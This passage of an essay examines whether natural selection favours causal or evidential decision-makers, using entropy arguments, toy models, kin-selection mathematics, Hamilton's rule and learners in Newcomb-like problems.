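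Williams describes a better reason to treat the two differently. Almost any state from the small set with low entropy would give us a universe like ours, so we could pick one without knowing the laws in detail. To get a universe in which entropy falls, we would have to coordinate all the particles with one another and with the exact laws. If we changed the forces very slightly, eggs in that universe would no longer unscramble. A low-entropy beginning is therefore much simpler to specify than an ending that happens to lead back to one.

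That supports tailcalled's preference for explaining the universe from its beginning, but not everyone will agree that it makes causation part of the world. *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* traces the causal direction in reversible theories to our preference for specifying initial conditions rather than final ones. *New Prospects for a Causally Local Formulation of Quantum Theory* (2024) explains why the laws alone can't determine a causal direction. If they are deterministic and reversible, and state a leads to state b, then the probability of b given a is 1, and so is the probability of a given b.

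A commenter objected that much of the argument depends on determinism, and tailcalled agreed that this was the most likely loophole. If chance events were biased towards lower entropy, a disordered universe could become ordered. tailcalled suspected that such a universe still wouldn't look like ours in reverse. When a fox walks across snow, one paw leaves many matching prints, which later melt. In reverse, matching prints form separately and then one paw removes them all. A common cause in the prints' past gives a reason to expect them to match, but a general bias towards order doesn't.

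### Causal direction in a toy universe

Ebtekar and Hutter built a mathematical model in which a causal direction emerges from reversible laws. Their simplest example has a memory and a walker on a number line. The walker takes a step of −1, 0 or +1, the memory copies the walker's position, and the walker steps again. The steps look random, but they are determined by hidden dice whose values are set at the start. The table shows what happens if the dice give +1 and then −1.

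| Time | Event | Walker | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The walker steps by +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The memory copies the walker's position | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The walker steps by −1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who knew every hidden detail at time 3 could work out the whole history backwards. But the history contains two strange coincidences when read from the bottom up. First the walker moves to exactly the number in the memory, although the two aren't in contact. Then, after the memory has gone blank, the walker moves to exactly the place where it began.

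The coincidences occur because the dice are independent of the visible state at the beginning but not at the end. If we start at the end, with fresh dice that are independent of everything visible there, and run the rules backwards, the coincidences disappear. The walker then wanders off instead of returning to 0, and causes come later in the table than their effects. In this model, causal direction always points away from the time when the dice were independent.

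If we read the walk forwards, the chance of each step depends only on the rule for that step, but if we read it backwards, the chance can depend on everything else that happened. So the model has an objective difference between cause and effect, and we can derive it without asking what would have happened if the walker had moved differently.

It doesn't make every counterfactual objective, though. Ebtekar and Hutter say that the model of the whole universe gives only probabilities. An intervention would change the rules, and there is nothing outside the universe to change them. They think interventions are useful for describing parts of the universe that face different outside influences, especially if there are many similar parts.

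Foxes are similar parts of this kind. But if every fox that decides causally is also resistant, comparing such a fox with the others doesn't separate the effect of her decisions from the effect of her resistance.

The model is also much simpler than physics. Its rules bring in a new, independent die at each step, and nobody knows exactly whether or how anything similar happens in the real universe. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore draw no firm conclusions about the real universe. But the model does show that reversible laws and a suitable beginning can produce a causal direction, which some philosophers have doubted.

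### Running evolution backwards

Before publishing the winning post, tailcalled tried another approach in the comments on *$1000 USD prize*, which was to invent a false causal history of evolution that still fitted every actual birth and death. In theory there should be infinitely many such histories, since any set of observations is compatible with many causal accounts, but tailcalled found it surprisingly hard to come up with even one.

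The first attempt changed the laws for everything that didn't happen. A ball that I dropped here fell, but perhaps it would have risen if I had dropped it a metre to the left. An account like this allows any counterfactual we like. But it can't explain why the actual history fits simple laws perfectly, unless we stipulate the whole history.

The second attempt reversed time. The universe starts from its present state, and each moment produces the one before it. In our example, the share of causal deciders falls from 75% of the 200 offspring to 50% of the 100 parents. Every number in the Price equation can stay the same, because the births and deaths are the same whichever end of the history produced the other.

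The reversed history fits the record, but in it the genes a fox inherits have no effect on her. Scattered matter gathers into a dead fox, which comes to life and grows younger. Her genes assemble in each of her cells through a vast coincidence in the motions of particles, and her conception is the last thing that happens to her. Changing her genes at conception would therefore make no difference to her life, which is already over.

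Changing a gene in the middle of her life instead would disrupt the precise coordination among particles that keeps entropy falling. Williams gives the example of opening a window in a world where entropy falls. This sends air molecules along slightly wrong paths, they disturb others, and the disturbance spreads until entropy is rising everywhere. Similarly, the changed fox would start to age and decay in the usual way, rather than grow younger with a slightly different life behind her, and in time so would everything around her.

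Williams infers that if causes are things that make a difference, a time-reversed world has no causes, rather than reversed ones. He finds it even more plausible to conclude, more cautiously, that we have no good reason to trust our causal concepts in a world where we can't change one thing and leave most others alone, because those concepts developed in a world where we can.

The third attempt supposes that the universe developed from a set of starting facts, which are each organism's genes at conception and enough extra information to fix the rest of history. This gives sensible answers about foxes that actually lived. But if one fox had carried a different gene, different cubs would have been born, and their genes aren't among the starting facts. Questions about those cubs' genes therefore go wrong in the same way as in the reversed history.

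tailcalled concluded that, among reasonable theories, only one notion of causality lets us talk about the effects of an organism's genes. This is plausible, but three failed attempts don't prove it, and the test already uses counterfactuals. tailcalled rejected the second and third histories because they gave bad answers to questions about what would have happened if a gene had been different. Someone who had no interest in such questions could keep the reversed history.

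Ebtekar and Hutter give a different reason to think that evolution runs in the causal direction. Suppose we put advanced creatures into the initial state of their model by hand. If we read the history backwards, it arrives at those creatures whatever the laws were, so they can't be adapted to the laws. The laws do determine the chances of mutation, survival and reproduction when we read the history forwards, so a population can gradually adapt to them. This argument is about adaptation instead of imaginary foxes, but it still compares several possible sets of laws, although a universe has only one.

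### The agent's point of view

Huw Price thinks physics alone doesn't explain why we can affect the future but not the past. He again uses the link between Berlin childhoods and doughnuts to show what physics leaves out. If we choose to raise a child in Berlin, a craving for the doughnuts tends to follow. If we produce the craving directly in an adult, we can no longer infer from it where she grew up. So the childhood causes the craving and not the reverse.

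In both cases, we deliberate before the thing we choose happens, so a choice can break its usual connection with the past but not with the future. Price concludes that cause and effect have their usual direction partly because agents like us deliberate before they act. He agrees that our direction in time probably comes from rising entropy, on which our existence depends. But he can imagine an agent acting on a virtual world where entropy runs in the opposite direction from entropy in the agent's own world, so that the agent's direction of control would differ from the direction of rising entropy in the virtual world.

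If causal direction depends partly on agents, tailcalled's order of explanation has a problem, because it explains where agents came from by saying that causes selected them. But the explanation isn't necessarily circular in a damaging way. Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. Even if being red is partly a matter of how things look to creatures like us, biologists can explain why our ancestors evolved to see red by pointing to ripe fruit. The evolutionary account of agents can likewise be correct, though we would be telling it from an agent's point of view.

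Williams disputes one of Price's reasons. Price argued that a world where entropy falls needs no more fine-tuning than ours, so creatures there would see cause and effect reversed. If Williams is right about how fragile such a world is, those creatures couldn't intervene in it without destroying the pattern that made it different from ours. That weakens the argument from reversed worlds, but it doesn't show that our deliberation is irrelevant to what we mean by a cause.

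### A description that escapes

One version of the descriptive claim is that animals with a certain gene left more offspring than animals without it, and that their descendants now make up most of the population. This version avoids Leong's circle, at least if "counterfactual" means a claim about what would have happened, but it requires "fitness" to mean the actual number of offspring.

Even the term "causal decider" brings back the counterfactual in Cooper's definition of a choice function if it refers to how an animal would choose in situations it never meets. We can avoid this by identifying the animals by their genes, or by a process that actually takes place in their brains.

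With this version, we can no longer say what made the difference. We also can't use it to predict what would happen in other circumstances. If the disease disappeared tomorrow, for instance, we couldn't tell from the record of births whether causal deciders would go on spreading.

To say that the animals spread because of how they decided, we also need causation. Someone who accepts causation as a basic feature of the world can say this without mentioning counterfactuals. But she can't define causation by interventions, and when she looks for evidence, she will have to take results from the animals she can compare and extend them to animals she can't. Leong could also say that we understand her claim only because we can already think counterfactually.

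That reply would be fair, but it matters only if she is trying to justify counterfactual thinking. If she just wants to know why most foxes decide causally, she can use counterfactuals as freely as Leong's optician uses her eyes. But tailcalled wanted a description that removes the need to justify counterfactuals by counterfactuals. The bare record can do that, but only because it leaves out whether deciding causally helped. It would be just as true if deciding causally had reduced each animal's offspring by one and resistance had added three.

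## Whether natural selection favours causal decision-makers

Experiments can test whether deciding causally gives an animal more offspring or fewer. In a drug trial, researchers choose at random which patients get the drug, so that on average the treated and untreated groups differ only in the drug and its effects. Mutation distributes traits among animals in much the same way, which is the main reason to expect natural selection to favour causal decision-makers.

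### Mutation as an experiment

A mutation is a change in an animal's genes, usually a copying error. Some parts of the genome mutate more often than others, but a useful mutation is no more likely to occur in the animals that need it. A new gene therefore starts out almost independent of its carrier's circumstances. Each cub then inherits one of a parent's two versions of a gene almost at random, with a roughly equal chance of getting either. Medical researchers use this in Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses inherited differences between people to estimate the effects of things researchers cannot assign at random, such as lifelong cholesterol levels.

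Suppose a species of ape has Cheryl's deficiency, with the same probabilities, and each unit of utility adds the same amount to an ape's reproductive success. Most of the apes eat a banana when they crave one, and among these apes eating bananas is correlated with migraines. Then two mutations appear, one that makes apes eat a banana every morning and one that makes them avoid bananas. Neither mutation affects an ape's potassium, so the daily eaters average −4.2 and the avoiders −5.2, as when a coin toss decided for Cheryl. The apes that follow their cravings average about −4.9. The daily eaters therefore spread through the population, as CDT's formula would suggest.

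Selection depends on the average success of the animals that carry a gene, compared with the animals that don't. That is a comparison of conditional expectations, like EDT's. But if a gene is independent of everything except its own effects, observing it and intervening on it give the same probabilities:

P(S | gene) = P(S | do(gene))

So EDT's formula, when we apply it to randomly assigned genes, gives causal answers.

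The assignment is never perfectly random. A mutation starts in one animal, and her descendants may inherit more from her than genes. If the first banana-avoider lived in an unusually fertile valley and her family stayed there, avoiders might multiply because of the valley. They might also multiply because of a helpful gene that is usually inherited along with the one for avoiding bananas. Migration and the shuffling of chromosomes weaken these connections over the generations, so a type's average success usually but not always reflects the type's own effects.

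This experiment varies genes for decision procedures, and such a gene affects what its carrier does, how other animals treat the carrier, and what relatives with copies of the gene do. All of these effects count towards the gene's success, whereas under CDT an individual considers only the effects of its own act. Natural selection and CDT agree if the procedure affects the world only through the carrier's acts, which is an assumption of the argument about deploying a program.

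### Causal knowledge in robust agents

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The example of a fox hunting voles shows roughly how the proof works. Digging in a field uses 1 unit of her energy and gains her 3 if there are voles, so she should dig if the chance of voles is above one third. Fields with long grass tend to have more voles, perhaps because the grass shelters them or perhaps because damp soil suits both. If a farmer mows the field, she may have to give up on it if the grass was sheltering the voles, but has no reason to if damp soil explains the pattern. A fox that gets this right without trial and error must somehow contain the information about which explanation is true.

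Her choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose someone clears the voles from a random share of the fields. The fox knows the share but not which fields were cleared, and she stops digging once that share exceeds one half. If she always chooses well, the normal chance of voles must be two thirds, because clearing half the fields would reduce it to one third, her threshold for digging.

Richens and Everitt generalise this. They consider every "local intervention", meaning a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the values of the others, and every random mixture of such changes. From the best policy for each mixture, they can almost always reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, for all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent's policies fall slightly short of the best, they recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall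 while the shortfall is small, and it may lack weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out good policies.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility but doesn't affect anything else that matters to its utility. Predicting a label fits this, but most hunting and mating doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs.
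- The best policy depends on the state of the environment.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where some variable changes only how spread out the payoffs are and leaves their average alone.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, and knows which intervention has occurred.

No animal's ancestors faced all the changes on this last list. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model. "Learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model. An enormous table of instincts could contain that information, so the theorem doesn't show that a robust animal imagines alternatives.

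The theorem also doesn't favour CDT over EDT. Richens and Everitt define a policy's value with Pearl's do(), so their standard of success is causal from the start. And an agent can have a perfect causal model without following CDT. Someone who knows exactly how Newcomb's predictor works, and that her choice can't affect what is in the boxes, may still one-box because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there.

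*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this work to agents that can pursue many different goals. It also proves that an agent which looks only one step ahead can choose perfectly without learning how its acts change the state of the world. An animal whose choices all bring immediate rewards might therefore need much less causal knowledge than one that plans. Researchers sometimes call such results selection theorems, because they describe what any agent must be like to pass a given performance test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for more of them.

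### When partners are alike

The isolation assumption fails when animals tend to meet their own kind. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, lists several ways this can happen. Relatives may live together, offspring may not move far, or animals may recognise each other or exchange signals. A type's fitness then depends on whom that type meets:

fitness of type A = Σ P(B | A) × payoff to A when it meets B

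The sum over the types B that an animal could meet is a conditional expectation, as in EDT, and Skyrms argues that the right framework for such cases is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the book that gave EDT its standard form. If animals pair at random, P(B | A) is just P(B), so the ordinary theory applies and defectors take over. With correlated pairing, a dominated strategy can win. If the correlation is perfect, so that every animal meets only its own type, the strategy that does best against itself must win.

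We can use the Prisoner's Dilemma to work out how much correlation is enough. Suppose that when two cooperators meet, they get 3 offspring each, and when two defectors meet, they get 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population, and let r measure assortment. With probability r, an animal is paired with its own type. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population, which may also be its own type.

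1. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, so its fitness is 3r + 3(1 − r)x.
2. A defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x, so its fitness is 1 + 4(1 − r)x.
3. The cooperators' advantage is the difference, 3r − 1 − (1 − r)x.

The advantage shrinks as cooperators become more common, because defectors then find more of them to exploit.

| Assortment r | Advantage when cooperators are very rare | Advantage when nearly all cooperate | Result |
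|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Cooperators die out |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Cooperators die out |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 | Cooperators settle at one third |
| 0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | Cooperators take over |

Cooperators die out if r is below 1/3 and take over if it is above 1/2. Between these values, they settle at the share that makes the advantage zero, x = (3r − 1)/(1 − r). At r = 0.4, x is one third and both types have 1.8 offspring on average. For comparison, r is about 1/2 for full siblings in the simplest genetic models.

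CDT agents that value only their own payoff will defect at every level of assortment, because defecting still dominates. Above r = 1/3, selection therefore preserves or spreads cooperation, which these agents never choose.

But this doesn't show that selection favours EDT agents, because the types in the table are strategies, not decision theories. To compare the theories, let x be the share of EDT agents and let everyone else follow CDT. All agents care only about their own payoff and know r and x, but can't tell which type they have met. The CDT agents defect. The EDT agents all reason alike, so each treats its own choice as showing what the other EDT agents will do. If it cooperates, it expects a payoff of 3 × (r + (1 − r)x). If it defects, it expects everyone else to defect too, which gives it 1. It therefore cooperates whenever r + (1 − r)x is above 1/3.

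At r = 0.4 that condition always holds, so EDT agents behave like the cooperators in the table and their share settles at one third. At r = 0.2, their reasoning can make their share fall. If they are half the population, each expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate, while the CDT agents get 2.6. The EDT agents' share falls until it reaches about one sixth, when they start to defect too and the two types become indistinguishable. Their mistake, as far as reproduction is concerned, is to compare cooperating with a world in which all EDT agents defect, when their share depends on how well they do relative to the CDT agents who are exploiting them.

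So a formula like EDT's can describe selection even when selection doesn't favour individuals who follow EDT. How well those individuals do depends on whether their evidence about their partners matches the comparison that determines selection.

### Sober on deliberation and evolution

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by imagining a rational animal that wants as many offspring as possible and asking which trait it would choose. In 1998 Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification and argued that it can mislead.

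His example was the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A deliberator who accepts dominance reasoning considers a single partner and defects, because defecting is better whatever that partner does. But natural selection depends on how well different animals do, and they may have different partners. If cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do, they can do better on average than defectors, even though each cooperator would have done better by defecting.

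The contrast is clearest in a simpler version of the game, in which cooperating costs an animal c offspring and gives its partner b. The cooperators' advantage is then

b × [P(partner cooperates | cooperate) − P(partner cooperates | defect)] − c

With the assortment described above, the difference in brackets is r, so cooperation spreads if rb > c. This is one form of the rule that the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. If r is zero, the advantage is −c, and the deliberator and evolution both favour defecting.

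Another difference, noted in Sober's *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, is that deliberation produces flexible behaviour, whereas natural selection often produces more instinctive and fixed behaviour. A deliberator can consider her particular partner, but the success of an instinct to cooperate depends on its average results across all the partners its carriers meet.

Sober noted that some decision theories reject dominance reasoning in cases like Newcomb's problem, and he made his conclusion conditional on that principle. If the imagined animal instead follows EDT and treats P(partner cooperates | cooperate) as evidence about its own partner, it chooses exactly the trait that selection favours. The heuristic still holds in that case, but the animal is then following a theory that causal decision theorists consider irrational.

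### Lineages and individuals

Inheriting copies of the same gene causes the correlation between relatives, so a defender of CDT doesn't have to concede that evolution is fundamentally evidential.

Suppose a mother's two daughters will play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. If both inherit a gene for defecting, they will have 1 offspring each. If a mutation in the mother makes both of them cooperate, they will have 3 each, so the mutation causes four extra grandchildren. Changing only one cooperative daughter's act to defection would give her 5 offspring instead of 3, but her sister would have none, so their mother would have one fewer grandchild.

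A daughter's cooperation is only evidence that her sister will cooperate, because neither can influence the other. At the level of the lineage, the same dependence is causal, because the mother's gene affects both daughters' acts and an intervention on it would change both. If someone who followed CDT could choose the mother's gene and wanted as many descendants in the family as possible, she would choose cooperation, like an engineer installing one program in two machines that will meet.

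Mutation can work as a causal experiment while selection follows conditional expectations, because the experiment is on genes, and a gene's effects include the behaviour of all its later copies. An individual that compares only its own possible acts ignores the behaviour of the other copies, which contributed to its ancestors' success.

Functional decision theory (FDT) comes closer to the lineage's point of view, since it tells an agent to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere. *FDT in an evolutionary environment* compares it with CDT and EDT and argues that it also performs well in classical games. But FDT doesn't match the lineage's point of view perfectly, because two daughters might share a procedure by coincidence rather than descent, and a mutation in one's family wouldn't then change the copy in the other's.

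Correlations that don't come from inheritance don't help cooperators. Foxes might all tend to cooperate in cold weather and defect in warm weather. Since two foxes that meet are always in the same weather, each one's cooperation is excellent evidence of the other's. But a mutant that defects in all weathers would still spread, at least if foxes pair at random. On cold days, while the mutant was rare, it would meet mostly cooperators and have 5 offspring to their 3. The weather plays the same role here as potassium did for the apes. When correlation comes from a shared environment, selection still favours defecting, as CDT advises, unless the environment also makes mutants more likely to meet each other.

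Even a shared gene doesn't help at first. The first animal with a new gene for cooperating has no relatives that carry it, so it gets 0 where a defector would have got 1. It can pass the gene on only if it happens to meet a cooperator or has other chances to reproduce. The formula with r applies once there are several carriers that can meet each other.

### Visible dispositions

Other animals can also respond to a disposition before its owner acts on it. Economists study this in models where animals inherit preferences that determine their behaviour, and the real payoffs determine how many offspring they have. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed such models in general, with random pairing. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out a population where everybody defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they can't, a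 stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own act. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both to defect.

A type that I will call matchers isn't necessary to reach this result but makes it easier to see.

Matchers cooperate with partners that are visibly matchers and defect against everyone else. If m is their share of the population, they average 3m + (1 − m), or 1 + 2m, while ordinary defectors get 1. Matchers therefore spread even without assortment, since a matcher that meets a defector gets the same payoff as the defector.

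The weak point is deception. An animal that looks like a matcher but always defects gets 5 from every real matcher, so it would average 1 + 4m while such cheats were rare. Matchers are safe only if their disposition is hard to fake. A little uncertainty about others' dispositions doesn't ruin the result. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that their main conclusion about efficiency, for outcomes where nobody randomises, still holds when players can see each other's preferences almost perfectly.

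Visibility doesn't always favour EDT over CDT. Suppose one animal sees what kind of partner it has and then moves first, cooperating only if the partner will return the favour. The partner sees this move before making its own. If the first animal cooperates, a purely self-interested partner will defect under either theory, because its act can't change the first move or give it any evidence about a move it has already seen. This is like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The first animal therefore defects against self-interested followers of both theories, while agents that reliably return favours get a payoff of 3.

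### Learning from rewards

An animal can also acquire habits during its own life by repeating whatever has gone well, a tendency psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent who learns this way in a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as EDT recommends.

Suppose an agent has faced Newcomb's problem many times, with a predictor who is 99% accurate about each choice. The agent will remember that one-boxing paid far more on average. These remembered averages are estimates of the conditional expectations that EDT uses, so if the agent repeats what paid best, it will one-box.

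This conclusion depends on what the predictor can foresee. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners that sometimes try acts at random and come to favour those with the highest average reward. The predictor knows the learner's policy (the probability of each act) but not how the randomness will turn out on a particular occasion.

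In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box adds 5. The chance that the opaque box is full equals the learner's probability of one-boxing, q. The average reward is 10q for one-boxing and 10q + 5 for two-boxing. Two-boxing gives the higher reward whatever q is, so the learner shifts towards it and q falls. But the average reward from the whole policy is 5 + 5q, so it drops from nearly 10 towards 5 as the learner shifts.

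Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it produces is a best response to the situation the policy itself creates. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer collects the experiences that would lead it to switch. Some learners never settle on any policy.

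The results are compatible because they differ in what is randomised. If the predictor foresees each individual act, the learner's experiments can't separate the act from the prediction, and learning favours one-boxing. If the predictor sees only the policy, random exploration works like a drug trial on single acts, and learning favours two-boxing. Mutation instead changes the whole policy. When the predictor responds to the policy, a lineage that always one-boxes earns 10 and one that always two-boxes earns 5, so selection between lineages favours one-boxing, even though learning within a lifetime would favour two-boxing.

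Bell and colleagues describe a more ordinary case with driverless cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which days. The trial may show that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little time to journeys. But if every car of that model is known to be careful, other drivers may cut in front of it, so that its journeys take much longer. The trial measures the effect of careful acts but misses the effect of being a careful car, which appears once the model is released.

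It also matters what the reward is based on. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer bases the score on how much money it sees the agent win, but if the overseer sees only whether the agent took one box or two, the agent's choice depends on how the overseer calculates the score.

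With a 90% accurate predictor, an overseer who uses EDT's formula awards 900,000 points for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even an agent that follows CDT will then one-box, because its act causes the score. Reproduction resembles the overseer who sees the money, since offspring depend on what actually happens. But an animal's feelings can reward acts directly. If selection has made sharing food with relatives pleasant, an animal that follows CDT in seeking pleasure may share.

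### When each theory has the advantage

Selection favours an act that CDT recommends, an act that EDT recommends, or neither, according to how the outcome depends on inherited behaviour.

| Situation | What selection favours | Which self-interested agents do this |
|---|---|---|
| An outside factor causes both the act and the outcome, as with the apes | The act with the better effects | CDT agents, and EDT agents who know enough to discount the correlation |
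| Partners meet at random and can't read each other | Defecting | CDT agents |
| Partners share inherited procedures, with r between 1/3 and 1/2 | A mixture | EDT agents cooperate and CDT agents defect, and both persist |
| Partners share inherited procedures, with r above 1/2 | Cooperating | EDT agents |
| Partners can read a disposition that is hard to fake, and move first | Returning favours | Neither |

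The Prisoner's Dilemma rows use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and other payoffs would move the boundaries. The rows also don't account for the resources that thinking uses.

Most animals face several of these situations, so the outcome also depends on how often each occurs. Suppose an ape faces both the banana problem and Prisoner's Dilemmas with assortment of 0.6. A simple EDT agent loses 1 unit each morning by avoiding bananas. While its type is rare, it gains 0.8 units over a CDT agent in each Prisoner's Dilemma. Its type therefore spreads only if it plays more than 1.25 of these games for every morning it avoids a banana.

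An ape that ate its bananas and also cooperated with its relatives would outcompete both. It might follow a third theory, follow CDT and care about its relatives, or have two unrelated instincts. Selection would favour it equally in each case if the behaviour and the resources needed to produce it were the same.

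## Whether evolved agents in fact decide causally

A biologist can't directly observe whether an ape follows CDT. She has to infer its decision procedure from its behavior, such as sharing food with its sister. This is hard unless she also knows what the ape wants, because two apes with different decision procedures may behave exactly alike if their goals also differ.

### Two routes to Hamilton's rule

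In the donation game, a simpler version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Sober's argument, an animal that helps has c fewer offspring and its partner has b more. Suppose an ape follows EDT and cares only about its own offspring. It treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, so it helps if rb > c. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which Skyrms (2002) derives in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* from the kind of conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

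Another ape follows CDT and values each of its partner's offspring at r times one of its own. Helping causes the ape to lose c and its partner to gain b, which the ape values at rb. So it also helps if rb > c.

Let b be 3 and c be 1. With a full sister, r is about 1/2. The evidential ape expects 1.5 more offspring from her help if it helps than if it doesn't, and the causal ape values her gain at 1.5. Both figures are greater than c, so both apes help. With a half-sister, r is about 1/4, both figures are 0.75, and neither ape helps. A biologist with a complete record of who helped whom therefore couldn't tell which ape was which.

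Biologists often describe such animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, which is roughly their own reproductive success plus their effects on relatives' success, weighted by r. Okasha and Martens (2016) test this description in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*. They compare the Nash equilibria of a game between two rational players with a given utility function to the outcome of natural selection. If the players care only about their own payoffs, they never help, so the two don't match. If each player's utility is its own payoff plus r times its partner's, the two match exactly, with both players helping when rb > c and neither helping when rb < c.

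Okasha and Martens add that other utility functions would work equally well in this game. For instance, we can add the same amount to everything a player gets against a helping partner without changing its best act. Even if we knew that an ape decided causally, we couldn't tell exactly what it valued from its choices in this game. Paternotte (2020) points out in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that the description also doesn't require animals to have elaborate cognitive abilities.

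People sometimes follow Hamilton's rule quite closely. In *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making* (2022), subjects stated the most they would pay for another person to receive $50. The rule predicts $25 for a sibling and $6.25 for a first cousin, and the answers agreed well with such predictions. A sister who pays $25 may simply love her brother, in which case she could follow either causal or evidential decision theory. She is unlikely to be a purely selfish evidential agent, because her brother wasn't choosing anything in the experiment, so she had little reason to treat her gift as a sign that he would give her one.

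### Where caring about relatives isn't enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, the effect of cooperating depends on what the partner does. Cooperation adds 4 to a defector's payoff but only 3 to a cooperator's. When r is 0.6, selection leads to a population where everyone cooperates. The table shows how a causal agent would rank the outcomes if it added 0.6 of its partner's payoff to its own.

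| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 | 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Defect | 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 5 | 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 |

This agent cooperates against a defector but defects against a cooperator, because defecting then yields 5 and cooperating yields only 4.8. When two such agents play each other, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to cooperate with probability 7/8. This is close to the behaviour that selection favours but doesn't reach it.

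Skyrms gives a more extreme example with clones. Two clones get 3 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Clones always do the same thing, so a type that cooperates gets 3 and a type that defects gets 2. But a causal agent that cares about its clone as much as itself, because r is 1, scores defecting against a cooperator at 7 + 1 = 8 and mutual cooperation at 3 + 3 = 6. It would defect if it expected its clone to cooperate, even though clones can never reach the outcome worth 8.

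Skyrms explains the mistake with a pair of brothers. One carries a rare gene for cooperating, and the other has a one-half chance of carrying it too. If a single copy makes its carrier cooperate, a brother who defects can't have the gene, so it makes little sense to weight his payoff by one half when he defects. Skyrms thinks the correction for relatedness belongs in a strategy's expected fitness, which can account for who is likely to meet whom, and not in each entry of the payoff table.

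### *Homo moralis*

A different goal avoids the problem. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe agents whose preferences combine selfishness with a kind of morality:

utility = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does

At r = 0, *homo moralis* is the selfish agent of economics textbooks. At r = 1, it does whatever would be best if everybody did the same, and Alger and Weibull call it *homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant. With r = 0.6 in our Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 1. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates in both cases, which is the behaviour selection favours.

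Alger and Weibull show that such preferences are evolutionarily stable when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and that the stable weight on morality equals the degree of assortment. Okasha and Martens trace the formula to a 1979 paper by the biologist Alan Grafen and find that it predicts the outcome of selection in every game in the family they study, even when selection leads to a mixed population. For example, at r = 0.4, the players' equilibrium is to cooperate one third of the time, and cooperators settle at one third of the population.

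*Homo moralis* can follow CDT, so this result does not favour one decision theory over another. It can take its partner's behaviour as given and pick the act it likes best. The thought "what if my partner did the same?" affects how much it likes each outcome, but need not affect what it believes its partner will do.

An evidential agent can get the same numbers from selfish preferences. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. The agent believes it meets its own type with probability 0.6 and a random member of the population otherwise, so it expects 3 × (0.6 + 0.4x) if it cooperates. If *homo moralis* thinks its partner will cooperate with probability x, it values cooperating at 3x + 1.8(1 − x). Both expressions equal 1.8 + 1.2x. For defecting, both agents get 1 + 1.6x. They therefore make the same choice whatever x is, although the correlation is in the evidential agent's beliefs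 and in *homo moralis*'s preferences.

So the causal altruist's failure counts against combining CDT with a particular goal, and combining it with a different goal avoids the failure. Alger and Weibull's result also does not show that evolution produces causal deciders, because they assume that individuals choose best responses to one another and let only the preferences evolve.

### What Martens and Okasha conclude

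Biologists face a similar choice when they calculate how selection acts on helping. Under the "direct fitness" approach, they add up everything that affects a helper's own offspring, including the help it receives. Under the inclusive fitness approach, they add up what the helper causes, including the help it gives, weighted by r. In the donation game both totals lead to rb − c, but rb stands for help received in the first and help given in the second.

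Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, argues that only inclusive fitness divides up the causes unambiguously, and compares its structure to that of CDT. The comparison makes sense, because a helper doesn't cause its partner to help in return any more than one-boxing causes the million to be in the box. But Martens's argument is about how biologists should explain the spread of helping. A causal account could correctly explain that spread even if the animals were following an evidential procedure or an instinct.

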